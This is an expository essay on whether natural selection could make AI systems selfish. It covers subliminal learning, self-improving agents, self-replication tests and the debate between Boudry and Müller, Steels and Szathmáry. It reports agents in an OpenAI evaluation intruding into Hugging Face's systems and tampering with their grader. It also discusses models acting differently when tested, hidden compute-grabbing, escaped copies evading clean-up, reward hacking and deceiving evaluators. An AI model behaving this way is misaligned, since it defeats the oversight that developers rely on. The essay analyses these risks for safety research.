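A fine-tuned model inherits behaviour directly from its parent because it starts with the parent's weights. A model can also inherit behaviour without receiving any weights, through *distillation*, in which developers train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains, this transfers much of a stronger model's performance to one that is cheaper to run. The student can learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word.

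A student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up traits its developers did not intend. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that hinted at the trait, then trained a student on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's. The effect also appeared when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning, and a teacher could pass on harmful tendencies as well as preferences.

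*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in models that anyone can download. In a test involving politicians, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen model named Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with about 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. In another test, a simple statistical classifier could hardly tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5, so a developer who screened the data that way would have missed the bias.

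But the effect was inconsistent. Students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. The Ministral model showed almost no effect from any teacher.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. One student model named wolves in about 98% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. The rate before training was about 9%.

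In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) then found subliminal learning in a small language model even when they trained all its weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. They also found it between different models. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* had still described the effect as absent when teacher and student come from different base models.

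But transfer between different models was much weaker. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different designs, only 14% of students developed a stronger preference than any control, and their median gain was 2.5 points.

Hidden inheritance therefore seems to occur mainly within model families. Companies have the most reason to worry when they use one version of a model to write training data for another version built on the same base. If a rival trained a different base model on the same output, that model would probably pick up little from random-looking numbers, but it could pick up more from ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through prose that researchers had filtered.

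None of this makes selfishness more likely than kindness. A love of owls does not improve a model's fitness, and a student model might absorb honesty from its teacher as easily as dishonesty. But cleaning the training data may fail to remove an unwanted trait. Retraining held back compute-grabbing in the earlier example, but if traits can pass through data that looks harmless, developers may remove them less often than they think.

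### Who makes the variants?

Biological mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, but most variation among AI systems comes from people trying to improve them, and AI systems now do some of this work. Lewontin's conditions allow for variation produced by design. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect design to speed up evolution, because useful changes don't have to arise by chance and a lineage can pass on what its members learned in use.

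Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system in which AI agents write their own successors. Each agent consists of a language model and the code that sets its workflow and gives it tools. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, and the parent studies the records of its test results, proposes an improvement and adds it to its own code, which produces a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

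The archive therefore contains mediocre agents as well as good ones. An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a higher score and fewer existing children, but every agent has some chance. Zhang and colleagues designed it this way because a change that brings no immediate benefit may lead to a better agent several generations later.

Over 80 rounds, performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests changes to existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Two simplified versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the improvements did not help produce further improvements. The other had no archive and always built on the latest agent.

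Lewontin's conditions all hold in this system because the agents differ, children inherit their parents' code, and agents with better scores tend to have more children. But only the code evolved, while the weights of the underlying language models stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the rule for choosing parents, which the agents could not change, so this is a breeder scenario with automated selection.

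Later systems change parts of this arrangement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by the productivity of a clade (an agent and all its descendants). This shifts selection from the single agent towards the lineage. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another system, Hyperagents, which can also modify its procedure for making modifications. An agent that can change how it improves itself still has to pass its developers' test. If it could also rewrite the test, it could raise its fitness without getting better at its work.

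AI's contribution to its successors is harder to estimate at a commercial laboratory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an estimate in September 2026. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any measured area.

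Claude models also did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, chat messages and other documents. Claude researched how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the grader may well do the same. Outsiders may eventually be able to check this. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees.

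Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not mean that Claude determines a quarter of its successor's character. Much research work, such as fixing data-processing software, may have little effect on how the next model behaves, and designing a system does not in itself make it resemble its designer. Claude's traits are more likely to pass on when it writes or grades the next model's training material, because that is close to distillation.

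The more immediate effect is on supervision. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. A company in a race will be tempted to relax that review, and Hendrycks expects people to lose control through this kind of gradual delegation.

### Which variants multiply, and who copies them?

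Some AI systems leave many more descendants than others. The IBM model had 18 children on Hugging Face, but only two of those had children of their own. The image generator FLUX.1-dev has more children than any other model on the site.

Unequal success does not by itself mean that selection favours a particular trait. A model may attract developers because its maker is famous or it came out first. A trait can also spread by accompanying a useful one, which biologists call hitchhiking. If a base model becomes popular because it writes good code, its descendants may also inherit its tendency to flatter users, even if the flattery did nothing for its popularity. Showing that selection favours selfish behaviour would require evidence that the behaviour itself makes systems spread faster. The Hugging Face records do not measure selfishness, so they can't provide that evidence.

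People currently allocate nearly all compute, so an AI system multiplies mainly when people choose to run it, buy it or build on it. Lo and Zhao worry that human control will weaken, but they accept that people still have considerable influence over which systems are deployed, funded and replicated.

AI systems are acquiring some of the skills they would need to copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that success rates on tests of these skills rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests took place in controlled settings, and the institute cautions that the results do not show that a system could replicate itself under real conditions.

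A score on component skills is hard to convert into a chance of success at the whole task. Suppose a system must complete four steps to copy itself and has an independent 60% chance of completing each. It would complete all four only about 13% of the time. But if it could try ten times without anyone noticing the failures, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk therefore depends heavily on how quickly people notice failed attempts.

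A population of escaped AI copies would grow only if each copy produced, on average, more than one further working copy before somebody shut it down. With an average of 1.2, 100 escaped copies would lead to 120 in the next generation and 144 in the one after that, while with an average of 0.8 they would lead to 80 and then 64, and the lineage would eventually die out. Better detection could therefore stop the spread without preventing every copy.

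Lo and Zhao report that in 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems, which were outside the test. That is more worrying than a good score in a controlled setting, but it isn't reproduction, which would require the agents to leave behind working copies of themselves that kept running.

Hendrycks is right that natural selection can act on AI by Lewontin's standard. AI lineages vary widely, though copies of the same model differ only slightly. Models inherit traits strongly when developers reuse weights, and more weakly and less predictably when one model learns from another's output. Fitness also differs widely, but it is much less clear which traits cause the differences. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's view that fully Darwinian AI is still to come remains reasonable if they mean systems that reproduce without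 people, which is a stricter requirement than any of Lewontin's.

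## Does human control of AI reproduction prevent selfishness?

Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on cases like this. They accept that natural selection, in the minimal sense, acts on AI, but argue that it need not favour selfish systems as long as people decide which systems multiply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also distinguish breeding from open competition, but they expect that AI's breeders may lose control of it.

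### More and less Darwinian evolution

Godfrey-Smith proposed ranking evolving populations by how closely they resemble a typical case of Darwinian evolution. In a typical case, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes in design cause small changes in success, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. Some cells, such as eggs and sperm, also specialise in reproduction. Many populations fit only part of this description. For example, most computer viruses multiply at different rates but never mutate.

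Boudry and Friederich use this scale to argue that AI is far from a typical case. They find it unclear whether its mutations would be copying errors or deliberate changes by designers. New AI systems may also differ greatly from old ones, because engineers understand enough to redesign a system from scratch. The scale gives a reason to be wary of predictions that biologists derived from typical cases, though it doesn't predict how AI will behave.

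AI also differs from animals in how traits spread. Animals inherit nearly all their traits from their parents, which biologists call vertical transmission. In horizontal transmission, traits pass between members of the same generation, as when one company copies a rival's idea. Boudry and Friederich expect horizontal transmission to be common in AI, especially where companies publish their models, and they argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix.

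Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a press summary of their paper, they compare an AI system that acquires ready-made code to two biological cases of borrowing a tool that already works: a bacterium acquiring a resistance gene from another lineage, and a cancer taking over developmental programs already in its host's genome.

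Both sides are partly right, because when developers copy traits from each other, it is harder for a single lineage to win but easier for a harmful trait to spread to all of them. Suppose one company's agent wins customers because it hides its mistakes, and every rival copies the trick within a month. The first lineage loses its advantage, and selection between lineages stops because they no longer differ, but all the agents now hide their mistakes.

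### Breeding for obedience

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people direct the process. Designers choose which changes to try, and then they and others choose which results to keep. The second choice affects the outcome more, because even random mutations lead to different results when somebody selects among them for a purpose. Owners often kill dogs that are aggressive towards people, or at least stop them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Developers will similarly try to weed out AI systems that show signs of deceit or a desire for dominance.

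Selection occurs with or without human choice, but Boudry and Friederich think human choice determines which traits it favours. The example of dogs supports their view.

Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. By this test, AI is domesticated today, since people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. It would remain domesticated even if AI did most of the research, as long as people still made those decisions. But their approval would mean less if they no longer understood what they were approving.

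However, people can control which systems multiply without choosing their traits. Darwin wrote of "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed without planning to, by favouring certain animals. Similarly, a manager who keeps whichever chatbot sells best has complete control over its reproduction, but may be selecting for flattery without knowing it. In most of the reassuring examples of domestication, breeders knew which behaviour they wanted and could recognise it.

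Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, because human control protects people only from traits that the humans in control dislike. People have bred some fighting dogs to be vicious, and Boudry and Friederich say that an army that selected its most lethal AI systems would be domesticating them in the same sense.

House cats complicate the test further because most choose their own mates. By this standard they are only partly domesticated, yet they live with people peacefully enough. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, reject the common assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control, and they find that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. The line may be just as blurred for AI, since a company can control the release of a model but not what happens to the copies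 that other people download.

Boudry and Friederich argue that it would be misleading to call spaniels selfish on the grounds that their genes use floppy ears to manipulate breeders, because the breeders' taste is enough to explain the ears. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more sympathetic to this kind of description. They ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, the compound that makes users high. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a point-by-point answer to their paper, that if AI manipulates people only in this sense, the worry is a familiar one about addiction.

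This part of the dispute seems to be mostly about what "selfish" means. If a chatbot spreads because lonely users can't stop talking to it, and they are worse off as a result, its behaviour is selfish whether or not it wants anything. But Boudry has a point about remedies, because a court can fine a company that breeds an addictive product but would have nobody to fine for a program that had evolved in the wild.

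### Would a useful machine want to survive?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similarly reassuring view by asking where goals come from. Living things must constantly rebuild themselves, a process he calls autopoiesis (self-production), or they die. Natural selection has therefore given them internal preferences that rule out some harmful actions before those actions kill them. An animal that dislikes bitter berries, for example, spits them out and avoids being poisoned.

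Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no such process to maintain. They produce outputs for others to use and take their goals from users' prompts. Heylighen concludes that they have no drive of their own to preserve themselves, dominate anyone or compete for resources. He thinks the real task is to make them apply the ethical values they have absorbed from human writing.

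This explains why a model might answer questions all day without minding being switched off. But Heylighen also says that animals acquired their drives because those without them died out. If AI systems that kept themselves running left more copies than those that did not, selection could give AI similar drives. His argument is therefore strongest while people supply the electricity, make the repairs and decide which systems to copy.

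He also describes a problem that doesn't depend on drives. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Teachers judged by exam results teach to the exam, and scientists judged by their number of publications write more papers of lower quality. AI developers' proxies for usefulness can become unreliable in the same way.

### Planes, reactors and cigarettes

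Competition could produce selfish AI even if no company wanted it. Boudry and Friederich take this objection seriously because markets can easily produce unintended results, but they answer it with the history of two other dangerous technologies.

Flying has become much safer while airlines have competed for passengers. Airlines publicise their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly, and those that skimp on safety risk ruin. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures and led to costly settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics predicted that the race to build cheap reactors would erode safety. The estimated frequency of damage to reactor cores has fallen over the decades, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents.

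These examples show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. But they don't show that it usually makes technology safer, and the two industries probably became safe for different reasons. Passengers share the risk of a crash, and an airline can't hide one, so customers have the motive and the information to punish carelessness. People who buy electricity usually can't tell which reactor produced it, so regulators presumably played a larger role in making nuclear power safe. Neither customers nor regulators will automatically correct an AI agent that cheats strangers on its owner's behalf.

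Boudry notes that tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. He uses the example to show that the harm came from people's intentions and not from blind evolution. That is true, but the example suggests that human control doesn't reliably prevent harm. The tobacco industry also had competition and human designers, and its customers bore much of the harm themselves.

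Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate than planes or reactors. Nuclear regulators can focus on well-understood failures such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI can do harm in many ways, from helping terrorists to concentrating power. But they argue that a technology with many uses also has to pass many different tests, and they see no reason why these would favour selfishness. That is plausible for tests of visible behaviour, but less so for behaviour that a system shows only when nobody is checking.

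Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand the inner workings of AI models. But breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history, and this ignorance didn't make their animals selfish. It did cause accidents, such as the potatoes Boudry and Friederich mention, which became poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Boudry and Friederich are right that ignorance need not produce selfish motives, since a poisonous potato has no motives at all. Still, by selecting for visible qualities, the breeders also produced a hidden and dangerous one.

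### Why AI may be harder to breed than dogs

In *Evolvable AI* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They consider evolvability a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals far more intelligent than itself, so an evolving AI system might become dangerous long before it became highly intelligent.

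Many of the examples Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give still belong to the breeder scenario. Developers already use evolutionary search to improve prompts. In the AutoML-Zero project, researchers evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and these programs rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider catastrophe less likely under breeding than in an open ecosystem. They add that AI is still held back because people maintain it and deployment rules limit open-ended evolution.

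But AI could still evolve much faster than animals, because AI systems can pass on what they learn in use. Developers can save what a system has learned in an adapter, a small add-on to its weights, or merge the weights of two models. Developers would therefore have less time to notice mistakes. If they replace a system every month and a fault takes a year to come to light, they find it 12 generations later.

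The main objection to the comparison with animals is that people select for different traits in animals and AI. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that farmers have selected for traits, such as milk yield, that do not affect human control over reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape control.

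Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the machines now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. In his view, intelligence doesn't bring a desire for self-preservation with it. Somebody has to program that desire, or it has to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that ability in general does not undermine control, but chess is a poor test of the abilities that worry people. A program that only chooses moves cannot use its skill to get past a password. Skill at writing software, finding security flaws or persuading people is much closer to what a system would need to escape. Such skill may not give a system a reason to escape, but it makes escape easier for any system that has one.

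Researchers also disagree about how many breeders there are. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify it cheaply. A laboratory may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at hacking.

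Boudry answers that domestication never had central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking about it, and those choices produced many different kinds of dogs. He thinks a similar diversity of tastes would make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

This works for traits that users disagree about. If half of all users want a blunt assistant and half want a gentle one, neither kind will take over. But if many users each have some reason to keep a system that gets around filters, their choices add up. The same happens with a trait like being hard to remove, which helps a system spread no matter what its users like. So the number of breeders matters less than whether their choices favor the same traits.

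### Digital worlds without a breeder

Computer programs have evolved without a person choosing which ones reproduced. More than 30 years ago, Tom Ray built Tierra, a digital environment in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. He specified no goals for them, so the programs that copied themselves most successfully became more common.

According to The Brighter Side of News, parasites then evolved that skipped the demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from nearby hosts. Hosts evolved resistance, which gave an advantage to parasites that could overcome it, and hyperparasites appeared that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also arose, and cheats invaded them.

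None of these programs had motives or anything like intelligence, so Tierra is good evidence that selfish behaviour can evolve without either. It supports the claim by Müller and colleagues that selfish replication in open environments reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even in very simple systems. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to people. The parasites exploited other programs because those programs had what they needed. Escaped AI systems might prey on each other more than on people, though people would suffer too if they needed the same computers as the AI systems.

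Avida, a later platform, comes closer to breeding. Each program had its own protected memory, and researchers rewarded programs for performing logic tasks. In experiments, conflict between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to the evolution of more complex functions. So setting a goal for the programs did not prevent conflict among them.

Tierra and Avida suggest different lessons for a breeder who selects on a proxy. Tierra had no proxy, and the shortcut that worked was to exploit a neighbour. A reward like Avida's favours any program that earns it, whatever else the program does. This causes little trouble when the reward is for a logic task, because the researcher can check the answer. Rewarding a system for seeming honest is riskier, since a dishonest system may earn the same reward.

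Boudry stresses that the newer systems that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe as "edging closer" to open evolution are nothing like Tierra. He is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents still have to pass tests that people set. But we can't tell from the comparison how much AI would have to change before it resembled Tierra more than a farm.

### If AI escapes

Everybody, including Boudry and Friederich, agrees that AI systems which competed and reproduced without supervision for many generations would probably come to strive for self-preservation and dominance and to resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich cite a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army encloses millions of robots behind a wall and lets them fight for control of the factory that makes robots. The winners reproduce, and each generation is deadlier. Boudry thinks it plausible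 that some AI will eventually go feral, either by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose.

Yet Boudry and Friederich doubt that escaped AI would necessarily undergo blind selection. They ask why a highly intelligent system would submit to such a bumbling process when it might plan its own improvements. That is a good question about a single system without rivals, but companies plan ahead too, and competition can still push them towards results that none of them intended. A thousand AI systems competing for the same chips might be under the same pressure, even if each planned carefully.

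Containing an escape would also create selection pressure. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect control favours whatever can get around it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 copies of a program have escaped and 10 of them are unusually good at hiding. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply equally fast until there are 10,000 again. The evasive share rises from 0.1% to about 5% after one clean-up, 71% after two and 99% after three.

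The same figures also show that quick clean-ups can avoid this. If survivors have no time to multiply between clean-ups, two clean-ups leave only about four copies in total, and a third leaves one or two. Selection for evasion requires survivors to reproduce, so imperfect control can succeed against a small outbreak, although it may make a large one worse.

Boudry expects an arms race between people and feral AI in which neither side wins for good. Hackers and antivirus companies have fought one for decades without a catastrophe, and people would have tame AI systems to help them hunt the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A commenter on his essay argued that feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than to bite them because they descend from animals that people bred. Escaped AI might similarly keep its tame habits for a while, though perhaps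 not for long if it evolves quickly.

The argument about parasites depends on AI continuing to need people. A parasite that kills off its hosts dies with them, so selection tends to limit the harm it does. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give the example of cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life that they didn't need. Feral AI would resemble a parasite while people run the power stations and chip factories, but it might become more like cyanobacteria if machines took over that work.

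### What can a breeder see?

Boudry's essay also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and he then condensed it into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. In the letter he agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but he thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that guesses about timing deserve little trust, because AI companies disclose little and AI progress may quickly accelerate itself. They added that AI systems had already copied themselves in experiments. They argued that this ability could make uncontrolled evolution possible, though they did not claim that evolution had produced it.

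The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, which allows cheap protective measures against serious harm before the science is certain. Müller and colleagues go further and want policy to be based on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that such caution can also do harm. He argues that it led people to oppose nuclear power, which prolonged the burning of fossil fuels, and led countries to suspend a Covid vaccine over blood clots, which Covid itself caused more often.

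A rule that always follows the most pessimistic expert does seem too strong, because it ignores how likely that expert is to be right. But the disagreement is smaller in practice, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Such a ban would give up few benefits, and the harm from a release might be hard to undo.

The more important argument in the reply by Müller and colleagues is that breeders of increasingly complex AI will have to judge it by its "phenotype", meaning its outward behaviour, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in every 100,000 uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If customers then use the system 10 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

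Boudry answers that breeders have always worked this way. They selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing what was going on inside them. Darwin made a similar point in a passage Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters."

Outward behaviour is a good enough guide for dog breeders because a dog behaves in much the same way whether or not its breeder is making a selection. An AI system may be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it, so its developers also need to establish that its behaviour under observation resembles its behaviour at other times.

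Boudry and Friederich find it close to circular to argue that an AI system might hide its selfishness to pass selection, because a system that schemes to protect selfish goals must already have them. For natural selection to produce those goals, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without provoking developers into selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

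This circularity can be avoided, however, because deception can begin without a motive. Suppose variants of a model differ by chance in how they behave during tests and at other times, and one takes extra compute only when no test is running. If taking compute brings any advantage, this variant will do better than one that never takes it or one that gets caught. Selection then favours the hidden behaviour, as it favours camouflage in moths.

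Boudry would say that a moth's genes benefit from deceiving birds, because they become more common if the camouflage works. He thinks that a language model already in use gains no such benefit, since its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. That may be correct within a single conversation, but it is doubtful across successive models. If developers train the next model on answers that users liked, an answer that pleased a user by misleading her affects the next model.

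He also argues that deception does not benefit models, because laboratories respond to it by retraining them. In support he cites the writer Will Rinehart, who finds that models have scored increasingly well on tests of alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people want). This is some evidence that domestication is working, but its strength depends on how closely the scores track behaviour outside the tests.

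The Price equation shows how much depends on that. Let *k* be a system's capability, *c* its controllability and *t* its score on a test of controllability, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose a system's relative fitness is 1 + *bk* + *st*, where *b* and *s* are the rewards for capability and for good test scores. If copies inherit their parents' traits exactly, average controllability changes in each generation by

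Δc̄ = b × corr(k, c) + s × corr(t, c)

The first term is the effect that worries Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. If more capable systems are harder to control, the correlation is negative, and selecting for capability reduces controllability even though nobody wants that. In Boudry's example of chess computers, the correlation is about zero. The second term is domestication, and its strength is limited by the accuracy of the test.

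As an invented example, let *b* be 0.2, *s* be 0.12 and the correlation between capability and controllability be −0.3. If the test has a correlation of 0.8 with true controllability, average controllability rises by 0.036 standard deviations per generation. If the correlation is only 0.4, it falls by 0.012. Test scores might rise in both cases. The break-even point is a correlation of 0.5, but developers cannot easily tell whether their test is above or below this threshold, because they would need another measure of controllability to check it against.

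Whoever controls copying sets *b* and *s*. A developer who sees controllability falling can raise *s* and accept slower progress in capability. Once strangers or the systems themselves decide what to copy, the developer loses that option, and *s* may drop to zero or turn negative. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to apply without measurable thresholds. They propose that developers assess the ability of the whole system around a model to evolve, in addition to the model's capabilities.

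More capable systems may also get better at recognising tests, which would weaken the correlation between test scores and true controllability. A test that worked for one generation might then fail for a later one, even if people never lost control of copying. Harris examines this possibility formally in a model of self-designing AI, analysing how selection acts when a system can raise its fitness by deceiving the people who evaluate it.

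## What do mathematical models of AI evolution predict?

In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much compute each design gets. The possible programs form an infinite tree, with the first program at the root and each program branching into the successors it might design. A program's code determines which successors it proposes, but people choose which ones to run, so fitness in this model is the compute they allocate to a program's descendants.

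Standard models of biological evolution assume small, random, reversible mutations, and their populations eventually settle into a stable mix of types, which may not include the fittest one. A mediocre type whose offspring are reliably mediocre can outgrow an excellent type whose offspring are mostly poor, as experiments with viruses have confirmed. The tree of AI designs has no stable mix, because one round of redesign may change nearly everything and no program ever recurs.

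### Why fitness need not rise

The simplest example is a single line, in which each program designs exactly one successor. Each generation then consists only of that successor, even if each program is worse than the last and fitness falls to zero. The selection term in the Price equation would be zero, because each generation contains only one type. A laboratory that relied on one AI to design the next and had no alternative designs would have little protection against such a decline, although Harris admits that it may seem odd for an AI to design successors worse than itself.

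To compare branches over the long run, he defines a program's *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of program *n*, and let *Z*(*s*) be the size of its descendant population after *s* generations, ignoring any cap on total compute. The lineage exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows without limit

A lineage's exponent is the geometric average of the factors by which it multiplies each generation. For example, a lineage that alternately multiplies by 1 and by 4 has an exponent of 2. Its arithmetic average is 2.5, but a lineage that multiplies by 2.2 every generation still outgrows it. After ten generations, the alternating lineage has grown 1,024-fold and the steady one about 2,656-fold.

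A program's exponent can't exceed its parent's, because the parent's descendants include all of the child's. In one of Harris's examples, every program has two possible children, one fitter than itself and one less fit, and the change in fitness halves each generation. The root has a fitness of 1. A lineage that always takes the better branch approaches 2, but one that starts with the worse branch never gets above 1. In the long run, every lineage that has taken the worse branch even once shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

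So the model favours programs that design successful successors. Clinging to a data centre would not help a program if its successors were poor.

Harris needs a condition he calls η-locking to show that fitness reaches its maximum. Every program must have at least some fixed chance η (the Greek letter eta) of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any reachable program attains or approaches.

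For any fitness level just below the maximum, locked programs above that level multiply at a rate higher than the level. The rest of the population can't grow that fast, because every unlocked program above the level keeps losing at least a fraction η of its offspring to the locked group. The locked group therefore eventually takes over. A weaker condition, in which each program has some chance of producing a child at least as fit as itself, is not enough, because average fitness may then rise and fall forever.

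A locked copy must keep its fitness as well as its weights. Laboratories do keep old weights, but a chatbot from 2023 is unlikely to attract compute as easily today as when it was new where customers compare each system with its latest rivals. The theorem therefore applies better to AI systems competing on a fixed test than to those competing in a changing market.

### When deception pays

Harris next gives fitness two sources, genuine capability and the deception of evaluators, and adds them together:

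f = f_C + f_D

He also assumes that the two traits evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no more or less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, total fitness approaches its maximum, which requires each independent part to approach its own maximum. Selection therefore favours both the most capable AI systems and the most successful deceivers.

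In an invented example, capability adds at most 10 to a program's fitness and deception adds at most 3. The best honest program has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceiver has 13. The ratio of deceivers to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.3 each generation, so after ten generations it is about 14 times as large.

However, the theorem describes only the long run. If deception added 0.1 instead of 3, the ratio would take about 70 generations to double, giving developers plenty of time to notice.

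The result also holds only if deception increases fitness. If evaluators catch most deceivers and cut their compute, honesty is the fittest strategy, and the same theorem predicts that honesty will spread. We can't determine from the mathematics which case we are in.

Independence is questionable too, because deceiving people may take effort that a program could have spent on real work. For example, a program might have ten units of effort to divide between the two. Each unit of work adds 1 to its fitness, while each unit of deception adds 2 for the first two units and 0.5 after that. The fittest program then spends two units on deception and eight on work, so selection favours some deception but not the maximum. But if capable programs are also better deceivers, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear, selection could favour more deception than this.

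### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests allocating compute to programs by their performance on a well-defined computational task, so that human judgement plays no part in their reproduction. He argues that selection would then stop favouring programs that deceive people, because deceiving a human evaluator would no longer gain them compute. He accepts that programs might still engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the test was meant to measure.

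*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that such a test might also select for breaking rules. In its model, copies of an AI agent sometimes have to choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. An automated scorer that checks only whether the agent completed the task is perfectly objective, but it favours agents that complete the task every time, whatever rule they break. Selection has this effect regardless of the goals the agents started with, because it acts only on what they do.

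Brennan and colleagues apply this to the OpenAI evaluation in which agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were scored only on whether they captured a hidden marker from a target program, and the intended route was closed for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. So a grading system can become a target much as a human evaluator can. But the investigation also found refusals and restraint, and Brennan and colleagues caution that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired their behaviour.

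A bad test for choosing which variants to keep is more dangerous when evolution is faster. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, selection spreads behaviour that some members already have, which can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. In Lamarckian evolution, members also pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, members generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest.

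But if the test measures the wrong thing, trying more variants only brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as its scores improve. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow.

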